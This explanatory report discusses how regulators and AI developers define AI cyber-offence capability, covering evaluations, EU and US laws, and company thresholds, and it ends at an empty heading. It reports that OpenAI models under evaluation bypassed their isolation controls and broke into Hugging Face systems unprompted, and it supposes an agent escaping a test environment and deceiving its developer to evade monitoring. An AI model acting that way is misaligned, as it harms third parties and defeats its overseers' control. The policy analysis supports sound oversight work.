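# Defining AI Cyber-Offence Capability for Regulation

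## What a rule on AI hacking ability has to define

Cyber-offence capability is what an AI system can do, alone or when used by a person, towards breaking into computer systems, damaging them or stealing from them. In 2026 governments began writing rules about it. A US executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary review for models above a certain level of cyber capability, measured by a classified benchmark, R&D World reported. In October China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical national infrastructure, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Both measures require someone to determine which models they cover, which is difficult because hacking involves many separate skills and defenders need nearly all of them too.

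### The stages of an attack

An attack on a company's network usually starts with reconnaissance, in which the attacker works out what machines and programs the target runs. Then the attacker needs a way in, which can be a tricked employee, a stolen password or a vulnerability (a flaw in software). A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about. To use a vulnerability, the attacker needs an exploit, a working method of abusing it. Once inside, the attacker secures a lasting foothold, collects passwords, gains higher privileges and moves from machine to machine until reaching the data or systems worth stealing or damaging. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the consultancy Booz Allen's ranking of AI models as attackers, divides this sequence into seven stages, but the boundaries between stages are conventions.

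AI took hold first in the early stages of this sequence. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that reconnaissance, the search for flaws and the deception of employees can all readily be done in fewer steps and less time. In September 2025, the think-tank study *Tipping the Scales*, from CNAS, still described AI mainly as a tool for single tasks such as research or writing code, only beginning to be able to run a multi-step operation. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 likewise found that AI's role was largest in the preparatory stages, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*.

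That picture was out of date within about two months. In April the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had Claude Mythos Preview, a new model from the US developer Anthropic, attack a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimated that it would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed all the steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22. The network was an easy target, with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In December AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a simulated network that was better protected and had no deliberately planted route through it. Two OpenAI models took over that network in every run they completed.

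So current models can perform the middle of an attack without help, at least in simulation. The tests give much less evidence about the beginning and end. A mistake in the December set-up let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside, and the network had automated protection but no security staff watching it, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Models may in fact be weak at staying unnoticed. In Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on isolated tasks in network attack and in exploitation, and 52% on evasion, about the same as its predecessor. Whether such a model can "conduct a cyberattack" depends on how much of the attack sequence the phrase covers.

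### Mythos Preview and dual use

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to release the model generally. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws before models of similar ability became common. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that a main reason for the restriction was the model's ability to assemble the flaws it found into complete attacks.

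Anthropic compared Claude Mythos Preview with its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, by having both try to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs the code in web pages, and Mozilla, the browser's maker, had fixed them in version 148. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

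Firefox also illustrates dual use, meaning that the same ability serves attackers and defenders. If a model finds a flaw in the browser's code and reports it to Mozilla, engineers can repair it. R&D World reported that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview's help. A criminal could use the same report to develop an attack on anyone who has not yet updated. The distinction between finding a flaw and exploiting it doesn't neatly separate defence from attack either, because Anthropic expected its partners to use Mythos Preview for penetration testing, which means attacking one's own systems with permission.

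So a rule cannot identify dangerous models by listing attackers' skills and leaving out defenders'. It cannot rely on the developer's purpose either. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, and that the skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A law on systems "designed for" cyberattack would not have covered it.

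A rule can control who gets the ability and when, and the timing matters a good deal. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the end, as they did from earlier automated bug-finding tools. The National Academies expect attackers to gain more in the near term, because repairs need coordination across teams and careful installation. Anthropic's own figures fit that near-term expectation. When the company announced the model, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. Anthropic has since widened access, admitting about 150 more organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026) and moving to three tiers of vetted access for security professionals in October.

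Some saw a break from the trend in April, but Meserole (2026) told a congressional hearing in June that the latest models' gains were in line with long-term trends, citing a forecast made in early 2025 for scores on a software-engineering test. Both accounts may be right, because general coding skill can rise smoothly while success at one demanding task, such as finishing an exploit, goes from very rare to common. The jump in task success is what matters to a regulator, and a smooth trend in general skill gives little warning of when it will happen.

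The restriction made it urgent for governments to define the capability, because a private company had set the threshold itself, using its own evidence. According to Cheng and colleagues, no public exploit test was hard enough to measure the model when it came out. R&D World reports that the spring's launches alarmed officials in Washington and influenced the June order.

### Capability, propensity, risk and harm

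A rule on AI and hacking could target any of four things, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about the others.

Capability is what a model can do when someone tries to get its best performance. AISI's April results describe a model that testers had explicitly directed to attack, and in December OpenAI's models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off. A capability rule can apply before release, before any harm occurs. But filters that block misuse don't count under such a rule, so a developer who wants to stay below the threshold has to remove the ability itself. The Chinese company Moonshot partly did this in October by removing cyber-related material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test, against 90.5% for a similar version without such measures, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new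 Kimi model*. Nobody outside the company had verified the figures, and the weakened model still outperformed its predecessor.

A rule also has to define what is being assessed. Booz Allen argues for assessing the model together with its tools, the software that runs it and its freedom to act. Anthropic similarly expects the surrounding software to become what distinguishes the most dangerous people who misuse its models. A regulator who tests only the bare model may therefore clear one that a skilled user can make far stronger within a week.

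Propensity is what a model tends to do, whether or not anyone asked for it. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal cybersecurity evaluation bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says nobody had instructed them to target the company. A test in which the examiner orders an attack cannot show whether a model would attack without being told to. A more capable model is not necessarily more likely to exceed its limits.

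Risk is likelihood multiplied by harm, and both depend on who wants to attack, what they can get hold of and how well the targets defend themselves, all of which lie outside the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that the December results were not proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. AISI's researchers note in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) that a real attacker would still have to get past the model's safeguards, gain a first entry and avoid or outpace the people watching the network. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore wants a threat scenario to name the attacker, the flaws, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact.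 A rule based on risk comes closest to what legislators care about, but it is the hardest to apply to a single product, because a model's risk falls when hospitals update their software and rises when they fall behind, even if the model doesn't change.

Actual harm is the easiest of the four to recognise, but a rule that applies only after harm occurs comes too late to prevent it. Harm also need not come from the most capable models. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson report. DeepSeek is a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download, and in June R&D World had placed the cheap downloadable models below the threshold in the US order. A capability threshold can therefore work as intended and still fail to cover attacks like these.

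Most of the rules and policies now under discussion are based on capability, because it is a property of the model and can be tested in advance. That choice is defensible, but it means that a high score is a reason to examine the risk and does not by itself establish how large the risk is.

### From wording to revision

An enforceable rule on dangerous hacking ability needs wording that describes the ability, a test that measures it, a score at which the rule applies, a designation that a particular model has reached that score, a duty that follows, and a procedure for revision. A hypothetical rule that "models able to conduct serious cyberattacks need approval" describes the ability and states a duty, but it leaves out the other four.

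Its wording leaves the main terms open to interpretation. "Conduct" might cover a model that writes the exploit while a person does the rest, or only one that works alone from start to finish. "Serious" could refer to the damage or to the difficulty of the target. Developers' definitions are far more specialised but have the same problem. OpenAI sets its highest cyber level, Critical, partly by whether a model can carry out novel attacks "against hardened targets given only a high level desired goal". Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to "fully hardened" targets, while AISI presented the network that the same model took over as hardened. Both may be right if they use the word differently, and a company facing a fine would choose the meaning that suited it.

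The rule needs a test of hacking ability, because without one it rests on unverified claims. The National Academies found no widely accepted framework for evaluating how well AI systems perform offensive or defensive cyber tasks. According to an expert survey reported by Cybersecurity Dive, a government with no benchmarks of its own must take capability claims "on faith". Legislators can avoid the problem by using a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the ability. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) describes how EU and US state laws tie the label "frontier model" to the amount of computation used in training. That amount is simple to check, but it would hardly reflect the difference between Moonshot's two versions of one model.

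A rule on AI hacking ability has to define what score counts as "able" and the test conditions for reaching it. Otherwise, two honest officials can test the same model and reach opposite decisions. Suppose the regulator adopts AISI's April test, in which Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of 32 steps. Without a threshold, neither figure determines whether the model counts as "able". A three-in-ten success rate is plenty for a criminal who can safely keep trying, but it may be too low for one whose first failure alerts the victim. AISI also found that the model was still improving when it reached the computing budget, so a test with a larger budget might have recorded a higher score.

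Even a clear score does not designate anything by itself. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and in September it declared that the model had reached it. Under the invented rule, nobody knows whether "cannot rule out" is enough, whether the developer or an agency decides, or on what day the obligation starts. A developer could go on testing for months and remain, formally, undecided. (The June order in the US left its central term, "covered frontier model", for the administration to define.)

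The rule also has to specify whether a company needs approval to train the model, run it internally, share it with partners or sell it to the public. A duty that starts at public release would not have applied to the internal evaluations during which the break-in at Hugging Face began. The rule gives no grounds for granting or refusing approval, so an official might accept restricted access of the Glasswing kind as sufficient, or refuse every model above the line.

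Finally, a rule has to define how its test can be revised. AISI spent five months building its December test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass it, but two did, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If the invented rule had named that test in its text, officials would soon have had a list of models that all passed, and they could not have identified the worrying ones without going back to the legislature.

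Two claims about this chain recur in arguments over AI regulation. The first is that regulators cannot write rules without agreed definitions. The National Academies lend this some support, but say only that the lack of accepted measures limits policymakers' ability to calibrate their responses. OpenAI, which such rules would bind, argues for setting consensus safeguards now and strengthening them with experience. The second claim is that definitions become outdated faster than rules do. The cyber agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand came close to saying this in June, when they warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). If both claims are fully true, regulators have to wait for an agreement that will be out of date soon after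 they reach it.

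## How laws and bills define dangerous cyber capability

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have specified which companies must look for dangerous capabilities in their AI models and how large a disaster those companies must consider. They have mostly let the companies decide how good at hacking a model must be to count as dangerous. Some laws and bills cover only models that attack by themselves, which leaves out the more ordinary case of a person hacking with a model's help.

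### The texts and where they stand

The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and developers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, found the Act "relatively vague" about how to meet these duties. The detail is in a Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Code's definitions still matter because regulators presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act.

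The United States has no federal statute of this kind. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report to the government until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It followed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

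New York and Illinois have since copied most of California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Amendments in March 2026 aligned the act with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but the main Illinois duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A similar Utah bill failed in the state senate after the White House wrote to oppose it (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

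Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the bill would stop states from imposing new duties in the areas it covers, and names the three state laws as the target. In November Trahan outlined a version that would let stronger state laws survive, but she had released no new text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill's prospects are uncertain. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved eleven AI bills by mid-September and none had reached the floor. Democrats take over both chambers in January, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy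 Roundup* that it is still unclear what Democrats will do about AI.

### Which models the laws cover

Under the AI Act, a model falls into the strictest class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition doesn't mention hacking. Because such a general quality is hard to observe, the Act presumes that a model has it if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations that make up training compute. The Commission can also place a model below that threshold in this class. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, tools and number of users, but it sets no score for any capability.

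A relative test, which compares a model with the most advanced ones, fits cyber capability badly. A model that can break into an ordinary company's network can still do so after several better models have come out. By then it may no longer match the most advanced models, which weakens the Act's reason for regulating it, even though the companies it could break into are no safer. The test also covers a leading model that is poor at hacking.

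The experts who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code assumed that the strictest duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. But they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years, and they urged the Commission to raise the threshold, let companies contest the presumption, or explore thresholds based partly on capability.

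The US texts set their compute threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. This figure comes from Executive Order 14110, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes, and now appears in all three state laws and the FRONTIER bill. They all define a "frontier model" as a foundation model above that threshold, and a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A system built only to find and exploit software flaws would fall outside this definition, regardless of how capable it was.

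In the three states, the heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that, with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million. New York originally used the model's computing cost instead of the developer's revenue. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), a model had to cost more than $100 million in computing and exceed 10^26 operations.

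The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) classifies developers by both revenue and spending on AI development. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion, both over the previous 36 months. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, presented the spending test as a way to spare start-ups, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

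The spending test makes sense because a company can spend billions on training before it sells anything, and the state laws would treat such a company as small. But the bill also requires $50 million in revenue, so a well-funded laboratory without a product would still fall outside the large tier. A company's size mainly indicates whether it can afford to comply. In the opening findings of SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

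### Help for an attacker, or an attack by the model

The state laws describe the danger itself under the name "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, gives the wording that the other two states adopted. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. A single incident has to cause the harm, and the model has to be involved in one of these ways:

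- It gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The assistance clause in SB 53's definition lists four kinds of weapon and leaves out cyber. Suppose a criminal has a model find a flaw in software that hospitals use and write an exploit for it, then runs the attack himself. The model gave expert help, but not with a listed weapon. The second clause doesn't apply because a person supervised the attack, and the third doesn't apply because the model obeyed its user. On a plain reading, the attack falls outside the definition even if it kills hundreds of people. The findings in SB 53 mention AI-enabled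 hacking among the legislature's concerns, and a court might give them some weight, but they don't add a clause to the definition.

The New York and Illinois texts have the same gap. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both repeat California's three clauses almost word for word. New York's earlier text also had the gap. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes that text's threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, which applied to the same four kinds of weapon and to crimes a model commits autonomously.

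The size of the gap depends on the word "meaningful". None of the state laws defines that word or "cyberattack". In AISI's April test, a person ordered the attack and Claude Mythos Preview chose and carried out the steps. That probably counts as an attack without meaningful oversight, since giving an order is different from supervising the work. The answer is much less clear if the person approves each stage without understanding it, or watches the screen and could stop the model but never does. A developer deciding whether its model poses a catastrophic risk can choose the reading that suits it.

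Earlier drafters tried to describe the capability instead. Executive Order 14110 covered models that could enable powerful offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities across a wide range of targets. "Enable" covers both models that help an attacker and models that act alone. The order counted a model as dangerous even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse. But the duty to report depended on the threshold of 10^26 operations until the Commerce Department set technical conditions for reporting. California's bill also had a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" until amendments folded it into "catastrophic risk", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

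The FRONTIER bill partly closes the gap by adding "cyber weapon" to the four weapons in the assistance clause. A model that writes destructive malware for a human attacker would then be covered if the expected harm was large enough. But the bill doesn't define "cyber weapon". A finished exploit or ransomware probably counts, but much of an attack involves neither. An intruder may study a target, trick an employee into giving up a password and move between machines with stolen credentials. A model that helps only with those stages has arguably assisted an attack without assisting in the "development or release" of a weapon.

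The bill also replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available". This avoids the question of who counts as an expert, but once a company sells a model to everyone, or lets anyone download it, the model's help is itself publicly available and could fall outside the definition. The summary from Trahan's office has "not otherwise publicly available", which would solve the problem, but the bill's clause omits "otherwise". A separate exclusion in the bill, for information available elsewhere, does specify a source "other than a foundation model". The sponsors probably meant the same thing in both places, and adding one phrase would make that clear.

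Of all these texts, the EU's Code has the broadest wording on cyber. It requires companies to assess "cyber offence" in every case, and defines it as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical systems. This plainly includes helping human attackers, whether by significantly lowering the barriers they face or by significantly increasing their impact, for instance by automating the discovery of flaws or scaling up attacks. A model that attacks without being asked fits better under "loss of control", another risk on the Code's list, so the Code covers both cases. The definition of cyber offence leaves some room for dispute, because a wave of crude ransomware can be large-scale without being sophisticated.

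### The trouble with counting harm

The US laws set numerical thresholds for harm instead of using qualitative terms like the EU's Code, but these thresholds are hard to apply to hacking. If a criminal used a model to extort $200,000 from each of ten thousand small firms, the total would be $2 billion. That passes the $1 billion threshold if the campaign counts as a single incident, but falls far short if each extortion counts separately. Losses from espionage are even harder to measure, since stolen weapons designs may have no market price. The laws include intangible property, which helps, but the California committee's analysis mentions an exemption for lost share value, which may be the most visible cost of a large breach. The FRONTIER bill also has such an exemption.

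Other exclusions raise similar difficulties. The state laws and the bill leave out the risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form. Security experts could argue at length about whether a working exploit, such as those Mythos Preview wrote for known Firefox flaws, is "substantially similar" to a public description of the flaw it uses. The texts also exclude harm that a model causes together with other software, unless the model materially contributed. Hacking nearly always involves other software, so a developer could raise this defence in almost any case.

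A harm test also requires a developer to forecast, before release, whether its model will contribute to a billion-dollar incident. That depends on attackers and defences, which no hacking test can measure. Two developers with identical test results could make different assumptions about attackers and honestly reach different conclusions about whether their models pose a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

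The duty to report incidents also depends on harm. In the three states, losing control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an AI agent escaped its test environment and broke into a company's servers without hurting anyone, the incident would not meet that definition. It might meet another one, for example if the agent had deceived its developer to get around monitoring. The FRONTIER bill counts any loss of control, even if nobody is hurt.

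### Who decides that a model is dangerous

The state laws use compute and revenue to determine which companies they cover, and they define the risk in terms of a catastrophe, but they leave developers to decide whether a given model has dangerous hacking ability. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. It sets no minimum for those thresholds. New York's law has the same rule, except that the description must be "in detail".

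These duties have some force. A developer has to follow the framework it has published, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model and avoid materially false statements about the risk. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the Illinois penalties as up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as in New York. From 2028 Illinois will also require an outside audit every year. The auditor will check whether the company has complied with its duties, but the law sets no threshold of its own. A company could therefore set its cyber threshold very high and still comply, as long as it explained its method honestly.

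The EU's Code limits the developer's choice more. For each risk on the Code's list, a company has to define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. For some other risks, a company may use a different kind of criterion if tiers don't suit, but not for cyber offence. The company also has to allow a safety margin for errors, such as tests that underestimate the model, and estimate when it will reach the next tier. It still decides how much risk is acceptable but, as CSET points out, it has to do so in advance, which makes it harder to loosen the limit when a profitable model is ready for release.

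The FRONTIER bill keeps the developer's own thresholds and adds outside supervision. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their precautions achieve "acceptable levels" of mitigation, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Each organisation would propose its own benchmarks and methods in its licence application. Government-approved private verifiers would therefore choose how to test hacking ability, and their tests could differ.

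The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding. This power, the bill's strongest, also depends on a judgement about harm. The definition of "imminent" adds only that the catastrophic risk is present or impending.

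The table sorts these texts by the five kinds of trigger they use, and the last column gives the attacks that their wording covers.

| Text | Training compute | Developer size | Relative capability | Harm | Developer's own threshold | Attacks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (rules in effect; Code voluntary) | Above 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | None | Matches or exceeds the most advanced models | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks; no figure | Yes, in measurable tiers | Help to a person and attacks by the model |
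| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Above 10^26, as an interim line | None | None | Serious risk to security; no figure | None | Both |
| California SB 53 (in effect); New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million a year for the heavier duties | None | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Yes | Attacks by the model without meaningful human oversight |
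| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Above 10^26 | Two tiers, by revenue and AI spending over 36 months | None | Same figures as the states | Yes, under federal minimum requirements | Attacks by the model, and help with a "cyber weapon" |

No column gives a hacking skill level that a government has set and published. The developer's own threshold comes closest because it can refer to cyber tests, but each company writes its own. The June 2026 US order on covered frontier models uses a government cyber benchmark, but that benchmark is classified.

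### Why training compute is a weak measure of hacking ability

Compute is attractive to legislators for practical reasons. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions, and reviewers must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, how simple the rule is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A count of training operations does well on all three criteria, while a hacking test does badly because nobody can run it on a model that doesn't exist yet.

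However, the count is a poor measure of hacking ability. The US texts add the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to the original run, so the common complaint that the count leaves out post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful one, is only partly right for them. But they don't consider the content of the training. For a model at the 10^26 line, cyber exercises that took 10^24 operations would add 1% to the total. If the exercises are good, they could improve the model's hacking by far more than 1%. Moonshot's removal of cyber material from training had a similar effect in the opposite direction.

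A count of training compute leaves out the tools a model can use. A model that can only write text needs a person to run its code and report what happened. With a command line, security software and a program that keeps track of what it has tried, the same model can test an exploit, read the error and try again, even though its training compute hasn't changed. An attacker can build such a set-up long after the developer has counted the compute.

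Running time matters for the same reason. Mythos Preview succeeded in 30% of its attempts in AISI's April test. At that rate, if attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. The same model is therefore much more dangerous when used by someone who can pay for ten attempts than by someone who can pay for one. Real attempts aren't fully independent, so the true gain is smaller. A larger computing budget for each attempt can also help.

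The EU's Code lists access to tools and computing power among the sources of risk, and requires companies to test their models with the sort of tools and techniques that relevant attackers would have. The European rules therefore take tools and running time into account when assessing models in the strictest class, but they decide which models belong in that class mainly by training compute, which reflects neither.

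A fixed line also becomes a poorer measure of ability as training methods improve, because later developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations. The FRONTIER bill lists algorithmic efficiency among the things officials should consider when they adjust the line. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one. The US definitions don't mention the computation used to train the larger model, so the small one could gain some of its hacking skill and stay well below 10^26 operations. Anyone who downloads a model below the line can also train it further for hacking, adding little to the total computation.

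A compute threshold still works tolerably well for deciding which companies must run tests. If it wrongly includes a model, the developer spends some time and money on tests, which can then show that the model is harmless. Missing a capable model is a more serious error, because these US laws don't require the developer of a model below the threshold to look for the danger. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their frontier models, but only encourages them to report such incidents involving models below the threshold.

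## The thresholds AI developers set for themselves

Developers covered by these laws have to define dangerous hacking ability themselves, because the laws don't. They do so in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which capabilities would be dangerous and what the company will do once a model has them. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The vaguer a company's threshold is, the harder it is to show that the company ignored it.

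### From a threat scenario to a threshold

A framework typically starts from a threat scenario, such as a gang with little technical skill shutting down a group of hospitals with ransomware. The developer then describes in words the capability that would make the scenario realistic, and this description is the threshold. The developer cannot directly observe whether a model "enables hospital attacks", so it runs evaluations such as hacking puzzles and treats high scores as a warning sign. Once it decides that a model has reached the threshold, the framework commits it to safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring users, restricting access or protecting the model's files against theft.

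OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model at the High level before releasing it. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, published a method for deriving a threshold from a scenario in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A company picks a severe outcome, drawing on past disasters such as the NotPetya malware attack or on expert surveys. It lists the steps an attacker must take and states its assumptions about the attacker's skills, tools and resources. Then it looks for bottlenecks, the steps that stop most attackers. If a ransomware gang can write a ransom note but can't find a way into a hospital's network, a model that writes better ransom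 notes adds little danger, while one that finds exploitable flaws adds a lot. The company should focus its tests and safeguards on the bottlenecks.

The Forum suggests checking whether a model does five tasks significantly better than other available resources: planning an attack, discovering a zero-day exploit, developing complex malware, gaining higher privileges inside a system, and attacking a hardened target on its own. It also suggests using training compute as a first filter and then comparing the new model with a reference model.

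According to the Forum, its members' thresholds have converged on two dangers. A model might significantly help people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, or it might carry out a whole attack without human intervention. The US state laws leave help for non-experts out of their definition of catastrophic risk, so the companies' policies are broader than the law on this point. But the policies mostly contain little about highly skilled groups, who could do the most harm. The Forum leaves open how to count many novices who each do modest damage.

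The method produces a description and a set of relevant tests, but no passing score. The Forum recommends judging several kinds of evidence together and admits it is still unclear which combination shows that a model has reached a threshold.

### The thresholds side by side

The table paraphrases the thresholds that the Forum and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compiled in January 2026. The last column lists words that two assessors could apply differently.

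| Developer and level | What the model has to do | Words left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws | "reasonably hardened", "operationally relevant" |
| OpenAI, Critical | With tools, develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention; or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | "many", "hardened", "novel" |
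| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | "sufficient uplift", "severe scale" |
| Amazon, critical | Give a moderately skilled person material uplift, beyond public research and tools, in discovering valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation | "material uplift", "moderately skilled", "high-value" |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Take over a company-sized network that follows best security practice, automatically and from start to finish | "best practice" |
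| Meta, Cyber 2 | Find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them | "reliable", "critical" |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | Cause widespread economic damage through large-scale, drawn-out scams | "widespread" |
| Anthropic, cyber operations | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | "significantly", "sophisticated" |
| Microsoft, High | Give people of low to medium skill meaningful uplift in highly disruptive or destructive attacks | "meaningful uplift", "highly disruptive" |
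| Microsoft, Critical | Give low-skilled people meaningful uplift in exploiting major flaws, or let experts carry out novel strategies against hardened targets | "major", "novel", "hardened" |
| G42 | Automate powerful attacks that could cause critical damage | "powerful", "critical damage" |
| Magic, critical | Among other things, cut an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold | "effective at real-world cyberoffense" |

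Anthropic's entry comes from version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Jackson and colleagues list no risk level for it. OpenAI, by contrast, ties duties to each of its risk levels. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework sorts AI-enabled attacks into risk tiers, considering how novel and persistent an attack is and how much of it the model automates. According to Jackson and colleagues, Anthropic did not explicitly link these tiers to thresholds.

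Other companies had no cyber threshold. xAI relied on a "basic refusal policy", and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk without saying what level would be too high. Alibaba and DeepSeek had published no framework, and CrowdStrike's researchers later found hackers using one of DeepSeek's models.

### How careful readers can disagree

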